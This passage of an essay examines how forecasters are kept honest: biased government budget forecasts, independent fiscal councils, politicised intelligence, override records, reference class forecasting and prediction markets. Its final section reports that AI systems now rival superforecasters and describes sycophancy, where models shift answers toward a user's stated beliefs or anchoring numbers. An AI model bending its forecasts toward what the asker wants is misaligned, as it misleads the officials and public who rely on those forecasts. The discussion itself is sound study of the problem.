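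Some of the optimism may be bad luck. Frankel had only about six three-year forecasts per country, and for many European countries the data cover 2001 to 2009. Even an honest forecaster looking three years ahead in 2006 would probably have missed the financial crisis. Comparing forecasters who faced the same surprises is more informative. Frankel cites research finding that Japan's official growth forecasts were less accurate than private ones, and that the White House budget office was less accurate about growth, inflation and unemployment than the Federal Reserve or the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which works for Congress.

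Limits on deficits can make the bias worse. Countries that use the euro agreed to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP. A minister who expects a deficit of 4% can find the missing 1% through unpopular cuts or tax rises, or can raise the growth forecast by two points, which on Frankel's estimate improves the forecast budget by 1% of GDP. In euro countries, budget forecasts two and three years ahead were more optimistic by about 0.5% of GDP for each percent that output was above trend. Frankel and Schreger, in *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone*, found that governments already over the limit were especially optimistic and kept forecasting a rapid improvement that didn't come.

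Budget forecasts would still be inaccurate without the bias. The three-year errors in Frankel's data have a standard deviation of about 3.1% of GDP, so eliminating an average bias of 1.5% would reduce the average squared error by only about a fifth. But random errors largely cancel out over the years, while bias accumulates. A government whose deficit is always 1.5% of GDP larger than planned will add about 15% of GDP in unplanned debt over a decade.

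### Who makes the forecast instead

In 2000 Chile, which depends heavily on copper exports, transferred two crucial judgements from government officials to panels of experts. Each year one panel estimates the long-run price of copper, and another estimates how far the economy is above or below its trend. The government chooses a target for the budget in normal conditions. It may run a larger deficit only to the extent that the economy or the copper price is below normal, and must save the extra revenue when they are above normal.

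Suppose copper sells for $4 a pound and each dollar of the price brings the government $1 billion. A minister who could declare $4 the long-run price could spend all $4 billion. If the panel puts the long-run price at $2.50, the government has to save $1.5 billion. When copper boomed between 2003 and 2008, Chile's government saved most of the proceeds and became very unpopular for doing so. In the recession of 2009 it had money to spend, and its popularity recovered.

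Frankel credits the panels with keeping Chile's forecasts free of optimism. The budget turned out better than the government had forecast a year earlier, by an average of 1.4% of GDP. But this average covers 1977 to 2009, and the panels didn't exist for 23 of those 33 years. The copper boom may also have made unbiased forecasts look cautious, much as the financial crisis made unbiased European forecasts look too optimistic. Chile's case is better evidence that a government can accept an outside forecast than that the panels made its forecasts less biased. Frankel also suggested strengthening the Chilean model with laws to protect panel members from dismissal.

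Working for Congress protects the CBO's forecasters from the president but leaves them dependent on their own client. The leaders of the two houses jointly appoint the director, according to the House Budget Committee's *Phillip Swagel Reappointed as Director of Congressional Budget Office* (2023). The term is four years, but either house can remove the director by passing a resolution, according to a Congressional Research Service guide, *Congressional Budget Office*. Congress also controls the agency's funding. In *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations*, Swagel asks a House subcommittee for $76.3 million for the 2027 fiscal year, 85% of it for pay and benefits.

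Britain created its Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) in 2010. The chancellor, who runs the Treasury, appoints the OBR's chair, but only with the consent of a committee of MPs. Ministers don't approve the forecast. In the *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), the OBR's three leading members take full responsibility for the judgements in it. They still depend on government for much of the detail. Departments use the OBR's figures for wages, inflation and so on to forecast individual taxes and spending programmes, and the OBR then questions those forecasts. The chancellor must give at least ten weeks' notice of a Budget, so a government can't easily rush the forecasters. The OBR presents the forecast to Parliament and publishes evaluations of its past forecasts.

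### Do independent councils reduce the bias?

Frankel and Schreger found less forecasting bias in euro countries that had adopted certain national budget rules, particularly those with an independent body, called a fiscal council, that provided forecasts. The councils may have helped, but governments choose whether to create one, and those already inclined to forecast honestly may be the most likely to do so.

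Suppose five governments overstate their future budget balances by 0.5% of GDP and five others by 1.5%. If the first five set up councils that change nothing, a comparison will still show one percentage point less bias in countries with councils. It is also hard to establish why growth and revenue forecasts in the Netherlands have been realistic by European standards. Researchers cited by Frankel partly credit the way the Dutch plan their budgets, but a country may plan its budgets that way because its politicians already like realistic forecasts.

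Comparing a country's forecasts from before and after it created a council would help, but the country might have created it after a crisis, when forecasts would have become more cautious anyway. A better test would use countries that created a council because someone else required it.

Even if the governments that create councils are honest ones that gain little from them at the time, the councils may later restrain successors who would not forecast honestly. That benefit depends on whether a council can survive under politicians who didn't choose it.

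### Britain and the United States in 2026

Richard Hughes stepped down as chair of the OBR in December 2025 after the office accidentally published details of the 2025 Budget early, as Markson (2026) reports in *HMT launches search for next OBR chair*. He did not leave over an unwelcome forecast. The Treasury didn't open its search for a successor until 20 February, so the two remaining members produced the spring forecast. In a hearing published by the UK Parliament, the government's witness maintained that the office was operating fully within the law with two members. The MP John Grady then quoted the law, which says the office is to include a chair.

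The chancellor nominated the economist Jonathan Haskel as chair in June. The MPs on the Treasury Committee consented in July, but complained that the Treasury had taken a "leisurely approach" and then expected them to hurry, according to a summary of their report by Beyond the Vote (2026). A chancellor needs the MPs' consent to appoint a chair, but can still leave the post empty. Nothing suggests that anyone delayed on purpose, but a deadline for nominations would remove the opportunity to do so. By the October Budget, Haskel was in post and Britain had a new chancellor, John Healey.

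In January, a member of the US House introduced a resolution to remove Phillip Swagel, the CBO's director. The Lobby News' *Removing the Director of the Congressional Budget Office* (2026) reports that it went to the House Budget Committee. Swagel's term expires on 3 January 2027, according to the University of Maryland School of Public Policy's *Swagel Reappointed as Director of Congressional Budget Office*. Congressional leaders who dislike the office's forecasts can then appoint somebody else, which may matter more than the resolution. A Republican Speaker and a Democratic leader of the Senate reappointed Swagel together in 2023, but when one party leads both houses, the joint procedure gives the other party no veto.

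Longer terms reduce this pressure, but they also increase what a president gains from appointing an ally. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, serves for 15 years. The office has found that the Trump administration repeatedly withheld money unlawfully. Rosenberg (2026) reports in *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role* that in November 2026 Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the White House budget office, to lead it. If the Senate confirms Ueland, the 15-year term will protect him from later presidents who want a different auditor.

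### How close analysts should get to policymakers

Intelligence analysts have argued for more than 70 years about how closely they should work with the people who read their estimates. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates in its early years, thought that analysts who got too close would lose their independence of mind. Robert Gates, who angered CIA analysts in the 1980s by editing drafts, later became the agency's director. According to Curlee, he worried more that policymakers wouldn't read analysis detached from the questions they faced.

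A textbook chapter for analysts, *How Do I Deal With Politicization?*, sides mostly with Gates. An estimate that arrives after the decision is useless, and analysts can't know when a decision is due unless they talk to the people making it. The chapter quotes Carmen Medina, a former senior CIA official, who distinguished neutrality from integrity. In her view, neutrality implies some distance from the client, while integrity means giving the client a complete answer even if it is unwelcome. She argued that analysts forced to choose between detachment and influence should choose influence.

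In 1992 Gates also told CIA analysts to "discard the academic mindset that says their work is their own". On this view, an estimate matters because it represents the considered opinion of a whole organisation. That is a fair point, but a manager could also use it to justify rewriting an estimate. Gates seems to have recognised the risk. *On the Politicization of Intelligence* (Tomes 2015) reports that he told managers to encourage dissent, and told analysts to challenge their managers and to resist simplifying disputes just to reach a consensus.

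Kent's remedy of distance has limits. Nixon kept Helms at a distance, but his administration still pressed the agencies to change an estimate. Distance means fewer meetings, but the president can still replace the CIA's director. An analyst who briefs a minister every morning but can't lose their job over an estimate may be safer than one who never meets the minister but can be fired for an estimate.

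Even with legal protection, an analyst who values the morning meeting may soften bad news to keep being invited. The textbook suggests sending each paper to officials in other departments as well as to the official who asked for it. If an analyst feels uneasy about showing the State Department an answer written for the Pentagon, the answer probably needs rewriting. This test takes almost no effort, but it works only when the departments disagree.

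### Standards and ombudsmen

After the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons, Congress passed a law in 2004 to make intelligence analysis more objective. Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets out the resulting standards. According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, analysts must be objective, timely and independent of political considerations, must consider all sources, and must follow nine more specific rules of method. The current version of the directive also strengthens the ways analysts can record dissent.

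Curlee points out that the directive binds analysts but not the leaders who suppress their work. The director of national intelligence can rewrite the directive, and leaders can use it as a pretext, as Curlee believes the CIA's director did in withdrawing the 19 reports.

The 2004 reforms also created an ombudsman to hear complaints of bias or political pressure. Curlee calls the arrangement "a complaint box held by the perpetrator" because the ombudsman works inside the office of the director of national intelligence and reports to the leaders who may be causing the problem.

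That is a little harsh, because in January 2021 an ombudsman told senators that officials in the office had politicised intelligence on foreign interference in the 2020 election. He also criticised analysts, some of whom had been reluctant to put forward work on China because they disagreed with the administration's policies. But senators had asked for this review, and it arrived two months after the election. The ombudsman also hadn't interviewed a former acting director whose edits were at issue, because the director had left the office and was outside the ombudsman's authority.

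The CIA has a separate ombudsman with a better reporting line. The U.S. Code's *Office of the Ombudsman for Analytic Objectivity* requires this official to survey staff about objectivity every year, investigate complaints, and report on both to the intelligence committees of Congress. However, the CIA's director chooses the ombudsman from the agency's current or former senior staff.

In July 2026 Curlee proposed that Congress put the analytic standards into law, so that a director couldn't rewrite them. Curlee also proposed letting the community's ombudsman report directly to the oversight committees. An administration would have to give written notice before dismissing the ombudsman. It would also have to notify Congress in writing when removing the chair of the National Intelligence Council, and the ombudsman would review the removal independently. Curlee would make the appeal panel's findings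 binding when officers appeal against losing a security clearance, because the head of an agency can currently ignore them.

Most of these protections would make retaliation more visible without preventing it. The clearance proposal goes further, because it would take a power away from the agency head. Curlee concedes that perhaps no reform can restrain an administration willing to bend the law. Recent experience with inspectors general, whose protections she wants for the ombudsman, supports that doubt. According to a Washington Post report quoted by Whistleblower Aid (2026), Gabbard placed an adviser in the office of the intelligence community's inspector general in May 2025, and the adviser continued to report to her. Whistleblower Aid represents a person who had complained to that office. The inspector general kept the legal protections, but the adviser's presence gave people with complaints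 a new reason not to trust the office.

A principal can also shrink the office that employs the forecasters. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in June 2026 Trump told his temporary intelligence director, Bill Pulte, to cut the organisation substantially and remove people Trump saw as political enemies. *Senate confirms Clayton as Trump's next intelligence director* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Pulte made repeated cuts before the Senate confirmed a permanent director, Jay Clayton, in July. Some senators had wanted a smaller office for years because they considered it bloated, so the cuts aren't proof of retaliation. But protecting an ombudsman from dismissal without notice does little for analysts who lose their jobs in a reorganisation.

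### Ignored forecasts and wrong questions

The main objection to independence is that it may produce honest forecasts that nobody uses. A president who can't dismiss an analyst can still stop reading the analyst's work, as Nixon did with his daily summary. He may also turn to advisers he chose himself, leaving the protected analysts with less influence than before.

Publishing a forecast partly solves this problem, because people other than those who commissioned it can read it. In October 2026 the Office for Budget Responsibility forecast higher borrowing and said the government would still meet its main budget rule, but by a smaller margin than before. Its report, *Rising energy prices and interest rates drive higher government borrowing* (2026), calls the margin small relative to the risks. Freedman (2026), in *The icebergs ahead*, describes the forecast as the one part of a budget that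 governments can't control, and uses it to list decisions that Healey was putting off. Healey could still put them off, but voters, lenders and the opposition could see him doing it. Intelligence agencies can't publish most of their secret estimates, although congressional committees can read some of them.

A government can also commit itself in advance to act on an independent forecast, as Chile did. This gives unelected experts power, since a panel's forecast of copper prices determines how much the government may spend. Frankel replies that elected leaders still choose the budget target, whom to tax and what to spend the money on, so the experts control only the judgement that politicians would be most tempted to distort. This approach would be hard to extend to war or diplomacy, because no sensible law would require a president to attack, or forbid an attack, whenever an estimate passed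 50%.

Independence also doesn't ensure that the forecaster answers a useful question. Frankel notes that American politicians have passed tax cuts with false expiry dates while openly planning to extend the cuts. A tax cut that costs $100 billion a year costs $1 trillion over ten years, but only $500 billion if the law ends it after five. The CBO has to base its main forecast on the law as written, so politicians can get the lower figure without influencing any forecaster. Intelligence agencies faced a similar problem before the Iraq war. The textbook chapter recounts that senior officials kept asking where Iraq's banned weapons were, which presupposed that they existed, when many analysts thought the better question was what had become of its weapons programmes.

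An independent forecaster can challenge a question like that more easily than a dependent one, because the client can't retaliate. The forecaster can answer the question as asked and also publish the answer to a second one, such as what the tax cut would cost if Congress extended it. But the forecaster can't tell which second question matters without understanding what the client is deciding. Gates's case for closeness is therefore strongest when analysts are choosing questions, and Kent's case for distance when they are answering them.

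The textbook also suggests that analysts and policymakers use close contact to agree in advance on the signs that would show a forecast coming true, which doesn't require either side to give up its opinion. Suppose a president expects a foreign government to collapse within six weeks and his analysts don't. They could agree on which defections they would expect to see by the third week if he were right. If none has happened by then, the analysts can show him evidence that is more persuasive than their original estimate.

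## Making decision-makers explain and answer for overrides

A council can give its consultants complete independence and still disregard their report without explaining why. The councillors can then say that nobody could have known if the project fails, or that they knew better than the experts if it succeeds. Several proposed remedies therefore place the burden on those who commission the forecast rather than on the forecaster.

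### Written reasons

Suppose the smaller city required a record of every override. The mayor would write down the consultants' 20% chance of failure, her own 10%, and her reason, that the hospital has signed an agreement to move to a site beside the line. Years later, anyone could score both forecasts by squared error. The mayor's would be 0.01 and the consultants' 0.04 if the line succeeded, or 0.81 and 0.64 if it failed.

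The city could learn little about the mayor's judgement from a single result. But it can test her reason long before it can test her forecast, because the hospital will have moved or not by the time the trains start running. Since the agreement is confidential, she could record her reason in a sealed note and leave it with the city's auditor.

Companies that forecast sales get similar advice. Planners should change the software's figure only when they know about an event that the software's forecast doesn't account for, give their reasons in writing, and later check whether the changes helped. *Against your better judgment?* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) describes an experiment in which requiring people to justify their changes cut the rate of needless changes from 85% to 35% and the typical error from 10.0% to 3.6%. Having to write down a reason may make people think harder, or it may be enough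 of a nuisance to stop them from tinkering.

Companies don't seem to get the same benefit. Fildes and Goodwin surveyed 120 forecasters, most of them American, and 69% said they documented their reasons for changing the software's figures. Yet documentation had almost no correlation with how much the forecasters thought their changes improved accuracy (0.09, where 1 would be a perfect match). These were the forecasters' own estimates, so a real benefit could have gone unnoticed. But when Fildes and Goodwin visited companies, they found reasons written in unintelligible shorthand and no system for looking them up. If planners know that nobody will read their reasons, they can enter the same vague one every month. Only 53% of the forecasters surveyed ever reviewed whether the changes had helped.

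A record can also mislead if it mixes up forecasts and decisions, as happened at the retailer whose planners entered cautious stock levels as forecasts. The form needs one line for the forecast and another for the decision.

Senior managers should also have to explain their overrides. In the survey, 57% of forecasters said that senior managers changed their forecasts, in 29% of cases without consulting them. Fildes and Goodwin also report that in Galbraith and Merrill's earlier survey, more than 60% of respondents thought politically motivated changes had made forecasts less accurate, and only 15% thought they had improved them. A log of the forecasts before and after each change would show whether the respondents were right.

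A company can go further and fix in advance how much an override will count, for instance by averaging the manager's figure with the software's. A manager who wants a final forecast of 120 when the software's figure is 100 can get around this by submitting 140. The company therefore needs to score the accuracy of the 140 as well as the average, so that the manager has a reason not to exaggerate.

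Curlee proposes a similar duty for the heads of American intelligence agencies. Directors could still overrule their analysts, but any recall or "substantive revision" of an analysis would require a written explanation, which the congressional intelligence committees would receive. The agency would also have to preserve dissents.

Some overrides could escape such a rule. In Baghdad in March 2005, a general about to speak to the president sat down at Curlee's laptop, deleted a graph of rising attacks and told her to print what was left, which she did. A rule about finished analysis might not cover a briefing slide. A director can also press analysts to revise a draft themselves, as Gabbard's chief of staff tried to do over Tren de Aragua. If the acting chair had given in, there would have been no override to explain. The rule would work better if agencies also had to keep the first draft.

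### Committing before the forecast arrives

A council can decide how it would act on each possible forecast before it receives one. The larger city's council would write down that it will build if the chance of failure is below 33%, and the smaller city's council would set its threshold at 14%. A councillor who later wants to build at 40% has to argue openly for a higher threshold.

The exercise also shows how much the forecast is worth. Suppose both cities currently put the risk at 20% and think that a proper study is equally likely to move it to 5% or 35%. The larger city would build without the study and gain $200 million on average. With the study, it would build only if the risk came out at 5%, for an average gain of $425 million. Its overall average would be $212.5 million, so the study is worth at most $12.5 million to it. The smaller city would not build without the study. With it,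 there is a 50% chance that the city builds and gains an average of $325 million, so the study is worth up to $162.5 million. If no plausible result would change a council's plans, the forecast is worth nothing as a guide to the decision, and the council should check whether it has another reason to buy one.

Announcing the threshold gives forecasters with a stake in the decision a target. Consultants who hope to win the design contract and know that the limit is 33% have a reason to report 32%. The council could have its auditor keep the threshold sealed until the forecast arrives, but the consultants may be able to work it out from the city's finances.

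Decision-makers can also escape their own commitments by ordering a second forecast or announcing that circumstances have changed, which will sometimes be true. Such commitments can hold, as when Chile's government kept to its rule for saving copper revenue even though that made it unpopular. But Chile applied its rule every year, and breaking it would have damaged a reputation the government was building. A council that builds one rail line in a generation has less to lose by breaking a commitment.

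### Comparing a project with others like it

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people planning a project focus too much on its details and too little on how similar projects turned out. They used the term "outside view" for looking at similar projects. *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2012) describes an experiment in which new college students expected, on average, to do better than 84% of their peers. Another group, who first answered questions about their own entrance scores and their peers', had expectations that were 20% lower, though still too high.

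Reference class forecasting is a procedure for taking the outside view. The forecaster chooses a set of similar completed projects, finds out how far their results differed from their forecasts, and adjusts the new forecast by that difference. The British Department for Transport's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), a review by the consultancy Oxford Global Projects, provides figures for this adjustment. Of the 132 rail projects with data on benefits, half fell at least 30% short of their forecast benefits, and a fifth at least 64% short.

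If ridership follows the same pattern, the council should expect about 21,000 riders instead of 30,000, with a 20% chance of fewer than 10,800. The consultants gave a 20% chance of fewer than 12,000, so their estimate of the risk was about right even though their central figure was much too high.

British transport planners have used the method mainly for costs. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes an early use, on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh in 2004. The promoters put the basic cost at £255 million and added 25% for surprises, making about £319 million. A comparison with 46 other rail projects suggested that this was too little, and the planners re-evaluated the line. The government now requires large transport schemes to add an uplift, a percentage based on past overruns. Park writes in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* that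 the practice has not caught on in the United States, although the American Planning Association has recommended it.

The size of the uplift depends on how much risk the principal will accept. Using the 2004 data, *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) calculates that a £4 billion rail project needs an extra £1.6 billion to have an even chance of staying within budget, or an extra £2.7 billion to reduce the risk of an overrun to 10%. A minister may reasonably choose either budget but has to name the risk, which makes it harder to pass off a willingness to gamble as confidence in the estimate.

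### What the uplifts have achieved

Oxford Global Projects concludes from several studies that reference class forecasting produces more accurate estimates than conventional methods. One covered 420 building projects in Turkey. Two others, of nine and ten British offshore wind farms, found that the method made projects more likely to finish on time and on budget. This is weak evidence for the method, because any method that sets a larger budget makes it easier to stay within budget. If a project with a basic estimate of £100 million gets a budget of £160 million and costs £150 million, it finishes under budget even though the method did not reduce its cost. The consultancy also has an interest in the method's success because it owns the database that the uplifts depend on.

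These studies don't show whether ministers choose better projects because of the uplifts. The review's figures can't either, because its rail projects date from 1964 to 2011 and most of them probably began before the British rule existed.

The easiest way to manipulate the method is to choose a favourable set of projects. If the council used only the 14 British rail projects with data on benefits, the typical shortfall would be 4% instead of 30%, and the ridership forecast would return to almost 29,000. Promoters could argue that British projects are more relevant, but 14 is below the 20 to 30 that Oxford Global Projects recommends. Even an honest choice of projects can greatly affect the result. The typical overrun for rail was 40% in the 2004 data and 19% in the 2020 data, which covered 355 projects.

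The last step of the procedure also lets planners reduce the uplift by arguing that their project is less risky than the others. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) warns that the optimism may return unless they have objective evidence for this. Large projects can also leave the standard scheme. In a note on its guidance, the Department for Transport explains that the high-speed railway HS2 used its own detailed risk assessments instead of percentage uplifts. Detailed knowledge of a project can be a good reason to depart from an average, but promoters generally believe they have such knowledge.

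Flyvbjerg, who helped introduce the method in Britain, accepts that it works best on honest mistakes. A city competing for national money has no reason to correct its optimism unless its rivals do the same. He therefore wants governments to require the method, withhold money from inflated proposals, and punish inaccurate forecasts.

### Suing the forecaster

*Why do the worst infrastructure projects get built?* (2011) quotes Flyvbjerg's argument that "we need to consider not only firing the forecasters but suing them too". Australian investors have tried suing forecasters.

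In 2006 RiverCity Motorway raised money from the public to build Clem7, a toll tunnel in Brisbane. Its offer document included traffic forecasts by the engineering firm AECOM. The Construction Index's *Aecom sued* (2012) reports that AECOM forecast about 100,000 vehicles a day within 18 months of opening, but the tunnel averaged 24,000 a day in its first six months of tolls. RiverCity collapsed in 2011. InfraPPP World's *AECOM settles lawsuit over Australian toll road* reports that the tunnel cost A$3 billion and sold for A$618 million, and that AECOM paid the creditors A$280 million.

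A separate claim by 696 investors settled for A$121 million, and the Federal Court of Australia approved the settlement in *Hopkins v AECOM Australia Pty Ltd (No 8)* (2016). Nobody admitted liability. Because both claims settled, no court decided whether the forecasts had been unreasonable.

According to the judgment, AECOM had prepared a "base" forecast for share investors and a more conservative "bank" forecast for lenders. The offer document summarised only the base forecast. AECOM had consented to this, but its client, RiverCity, was selling the shares. So even a careful forecaster could end up in court over what a client chose to publish.

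Forecasters have reason to fear lawsuits on this scale. *AECOM faces lawsuit over Clem7 traffic modelling forecasts* (2011), a blog post relaying a newspaper report, puts AECOM's fee at A$1.5 million and says the firm believed its liability was limited to A$500,000. If the fee is right, the payment to creditors was nearly 190 times as large. Even a 1% chance of such a payment would cost a firm A$2.8 million on average, more than the reported fee. AECOM stopped forecasting traffic for Australian toll roads. Another engineering firm, Arup, settled a claim over Brisbane's Airport Link, where its forecast was about four times the actual traffic, but the trade magazine ENR reported that Arup was believed to be still offering such forecasts.

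Liability may replace one bias with another, since it gives firms that stay in the business a reason to forecast low. Investors can sue over a road that attracts too little traffic, but hardly anyone can sue over a useful road that was never built because of a pessimistic forecast. Liability may also drive away the careful firms first, since they are the ones that take the risk of a lawsuit seriously.

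The client faces a weaker threat. RiverCity was already insolvent when AECOM filed claims against two of its companies and eight other parties, including builders, a bank and a law firm. The settlement terms are confidential, so outsiders can't tell who paid. Arup likewise dropped its claim against the project's lead investor, the bank Macquarie, when it settled.

Governments had helped to create the demand for high forecasts. The Parliament of Australia's *Financial arrangements for toll roads* quotes evidence that several concessions went to whoever offered the state the most money upfront, which turned bidding into "a competition on traffic numbers". A bidder that expected more traffic could offer more. Suing a consultant does not change the terms of such a tender. Oxera's *Disincentivising overbidding for toll road concessions* (2012), a consultancy report for the Australian government,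 adds that in many countries traffic consultants received large success fees.

Oxera therefore recommends making overoptimistic bids expensive. A government could demand a deposit that rises with the size of the bid, require investors to keep their own money in the road, and pay for an independent check of every forecast. It could also copy the English and Welsh water regulator, which asked companies to forecast their spending and used those forecasts to set the prices they could charge. A company that exaggerated could charge more, but it would lose a reward for accuracy that was worth more than the extra income. A similar scheme for toll roads would reward accurate traffic forecasts, so bidders would gain less by hiring an optimistic forecaster.

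It is hard to say whether the lawsuits have improved traffic forecasts. By 2012, three years before AECOM settled with the creditors, the government had already found that earlier failures were making investors less willing to take on traffic risk. Any later caution could come from those failures rather than from the lawsuits.

### Tournaments and prediction markets

Principals can ignore inconvenient forecasts more easily when they have several to choose from and no record of who is usually right. In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities for the same events, and the organisers score them afterwards. A prediction market produces a similar record through trading. Either can give the principal a single dated probability that combines many opinions. If public scores had existed for the advisers who disagreed about bin Laden, a president who preferred the lowest estimate would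 have had to explain why he trusted the adviser who gave it over others with better records.

Such markets can be accurate. In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), the economists Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied internal markets at Google, Ford and a third company. The markets' forecasts had up to 25% lower average squared error than those of the companies' own experts. Google's employees were too optimistic about their company, but the markets' errors generally shrank over time. Despite the markets' accuracy, Google let its first one lapse.

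American intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market for about a decade, until 2020. Laura Resnick Samotin, Jeffrey Friedman and Michael Horowitz interviewed national security professionals about why the agencies had never made such forecasts a regular part of their reports. The main obstacles were bureaucratic politics, decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and ignorance of what the platforms could do. The interviews explain why the market had few defenders, but not exactly who closed it or why.

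The British government opened a similar platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020 and has also closed it. The reasons are less well documented, but the head of the Swift Centre recalls that most officials asked about large forecasting reports laughed and said they had no time to read them. Officials who never open the platform have no need to read it selectively, and those who do can still avoid embarrassing forecasts by leaving off the questions that might produce them.

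### The 2026 dispute over funding

Much of the money for public forecasting has come from people associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. In 2026 a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction platform Manifold argued in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* that the movement had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting without being able to show that it had improved decisions. The forecaster contrasted this with charities that distribute bed nets, arguing that they can count lives saved. The forecaster also compared forecasting to cryptocurrency, as a tool whose admirers look for problems to solve with it.

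In a February update to a *Request for Proposals*, Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest funder in this area, had already announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. The fund became inactive on 30 March, though Coefficient Giving still makes some forecasting grants through other programmes. A commenter on the post put the fund's 2025 grants at $15.9 million.

Some of the replies conceded a lot. The Swift Centre denied the post's claim that it had received millions in grants, but agreed that funders had spent too much on platforms and research. It wanted more money for work inside institutions, which it sells, and said it was advising a British minister's team on a central policy.

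The post says the Forecasting Research Institute has received tens of millions of dollars. Its chief executive replied that much of its influence was confidential, and that it had advised AI companies on their safety policies and American officials on national security. In one public example, forecasters in a tournament expected AI systems to reach top scores on most existing tests within a few years, which helped persuade Coefficient Giving to fund better tests. The chief executive also argued that critics should compare forecasting research with think tanks, whose effects are just as hard to measure. The comparison is fair, but it supports doubting think tanks as much as trusting forecasters. Outsiders can't check the confidential cases, and the people describing them depend on the funding.

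A staff member at Founders Pledge, a charity that has funded forecasting, thought no important institution would act differently on a forecast of 65% than on one of 63%, so there was little point in paying for more precision. The staff member defended forecasting on different grounds, arguing that producing a forecast makes people agree on a question, write down their reasoning and notice where they disagree. If that is the main benefit, a government could get much of it from an override record and a threshold agreed in advance, without running a tournament.

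The two sides mostly disagree about what the lack of visible results means. The post treats it as evidence of failure after years of heavy spending, while several defenders think efforts to use forecasts in actual decisions have barely begun. One researcher in the discussion is planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decision-making. The trial would be most informative if participants recorded what they intended to do before some of them saw a forecast. Otherwise, an official who would have made the same choice anyway could easily be mistaken for one the forecast helped.

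The institute's chief executive also expects AI to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper, which would remove most of the objection about cost. Officials could then put their exact question to a system, upload confidential documents and ask for the reasoning behind the answer. But an official who disliked the first answer could also keep rephrasing the question until they got one they liked, without anybody else knowing.

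## Whether AI forecasters bend toward the person asking

An official who keeps rephrasing a question until an AI system gives a convenient answer can do more harm when people believe AI forecasts. By late 2026 they had good reason to, because the best AI systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on the kinds of question used in forecasting tournaments.

### How accurate AI forecasts are

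ForecastBench, a public ranking, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people whose past forecasts were unusually accurate. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. AI systems had already matched superforecasters in May on questions drawn from data series such as share prices. The other questions come from prediction platforms and more often concern one-off events. Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on these.

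The xAI and DeepMind systems may be slightly worse than the superforecasters, even if their accuracy is "indistinguishable". If they were equally accurate, the systems would do this badly by chance about 15% of the time. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate to compare them with AI forecasts made since.

Good Judgment, which has a stake in the matter because it sells superforecasters' work, objects to that old baseline. Its *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they do better in teams. A more troubling objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. The institute had earlier found that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench by 11 August had reliably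 beaten the market price they received. The superforecasters' median hadn't either, so the problem isn't unique to AI. But accuracy that depends on having a market price won't help a city council much, because it can't find one for its own rail line.

The forecasting platform Metaculus collects new human forecasts every season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities for what happened, so an average lead of 0.26 points is equivalent to the professionals giving the outcome 50% and the bots giving it 49.9%. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points, equivalent to 50% against 41%. Four of the ten professionals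 still beat every individual bot in summer 2026.

Open competitions show a similar picture. On 20 August AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, including first. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, compares such results to exhibition matches, but had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters and now thinks they are close. (De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters.)

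Clients often need conditional forecasts, such as how many people will ride if the trains run every ten minutes, and AI seems weaker at these. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander in November that they thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. Alexander also notes that specialised systems get the best results, and that ordinary chatbots, which an official in a hurry will probably use, are about six months behind.

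### How a system with no career to protect can flatter

An AI system can shift its answer toward what the person asking appears to believe or want, even though it has no bonus to lose. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy.

One likely cause is that developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) cites research showing that people give higher ratings to responses that affirm their views, and so do models trained to imitate those ratings. A rater who can't check an answer is in much the same position as Prendergast's manager, who paid her subordinate for agreeing with her. Her subordinate had a reason to be honest again once she stopped paying for agreement, but a trained model still tends to agree with a client who would rather hear the truth.

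The client also has to reveal a preference, which is easy to do. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) cites research showing that phrases such as "I'm sure" and "I think" can significantly change a model's answer. A client who words the question carefully may still have given an opinion in an earlier conversation. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* says that, at worst, a chatbot will work out a user's opinion from the chat history and repeat it.

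A number in the question can act as an anchor, an initial figure that pulls an estimate toward itself even if it carries no information. To measure this, *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) compares a model's estimates after a high anchor and a low one:

anchoring index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

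The index is 0 if the anchors make no difference and 1 if the estimates differ by as much as the anchors do. Suppose the transport director mentions 45,000 riders when she asks for a forecast and gets 33,000, while a sceptical colleague using the same system mentions 15,000 and gets 27,000. Their forecasts differ by 6,000 riders and their anchors by 30,000, so the index is 0.2.

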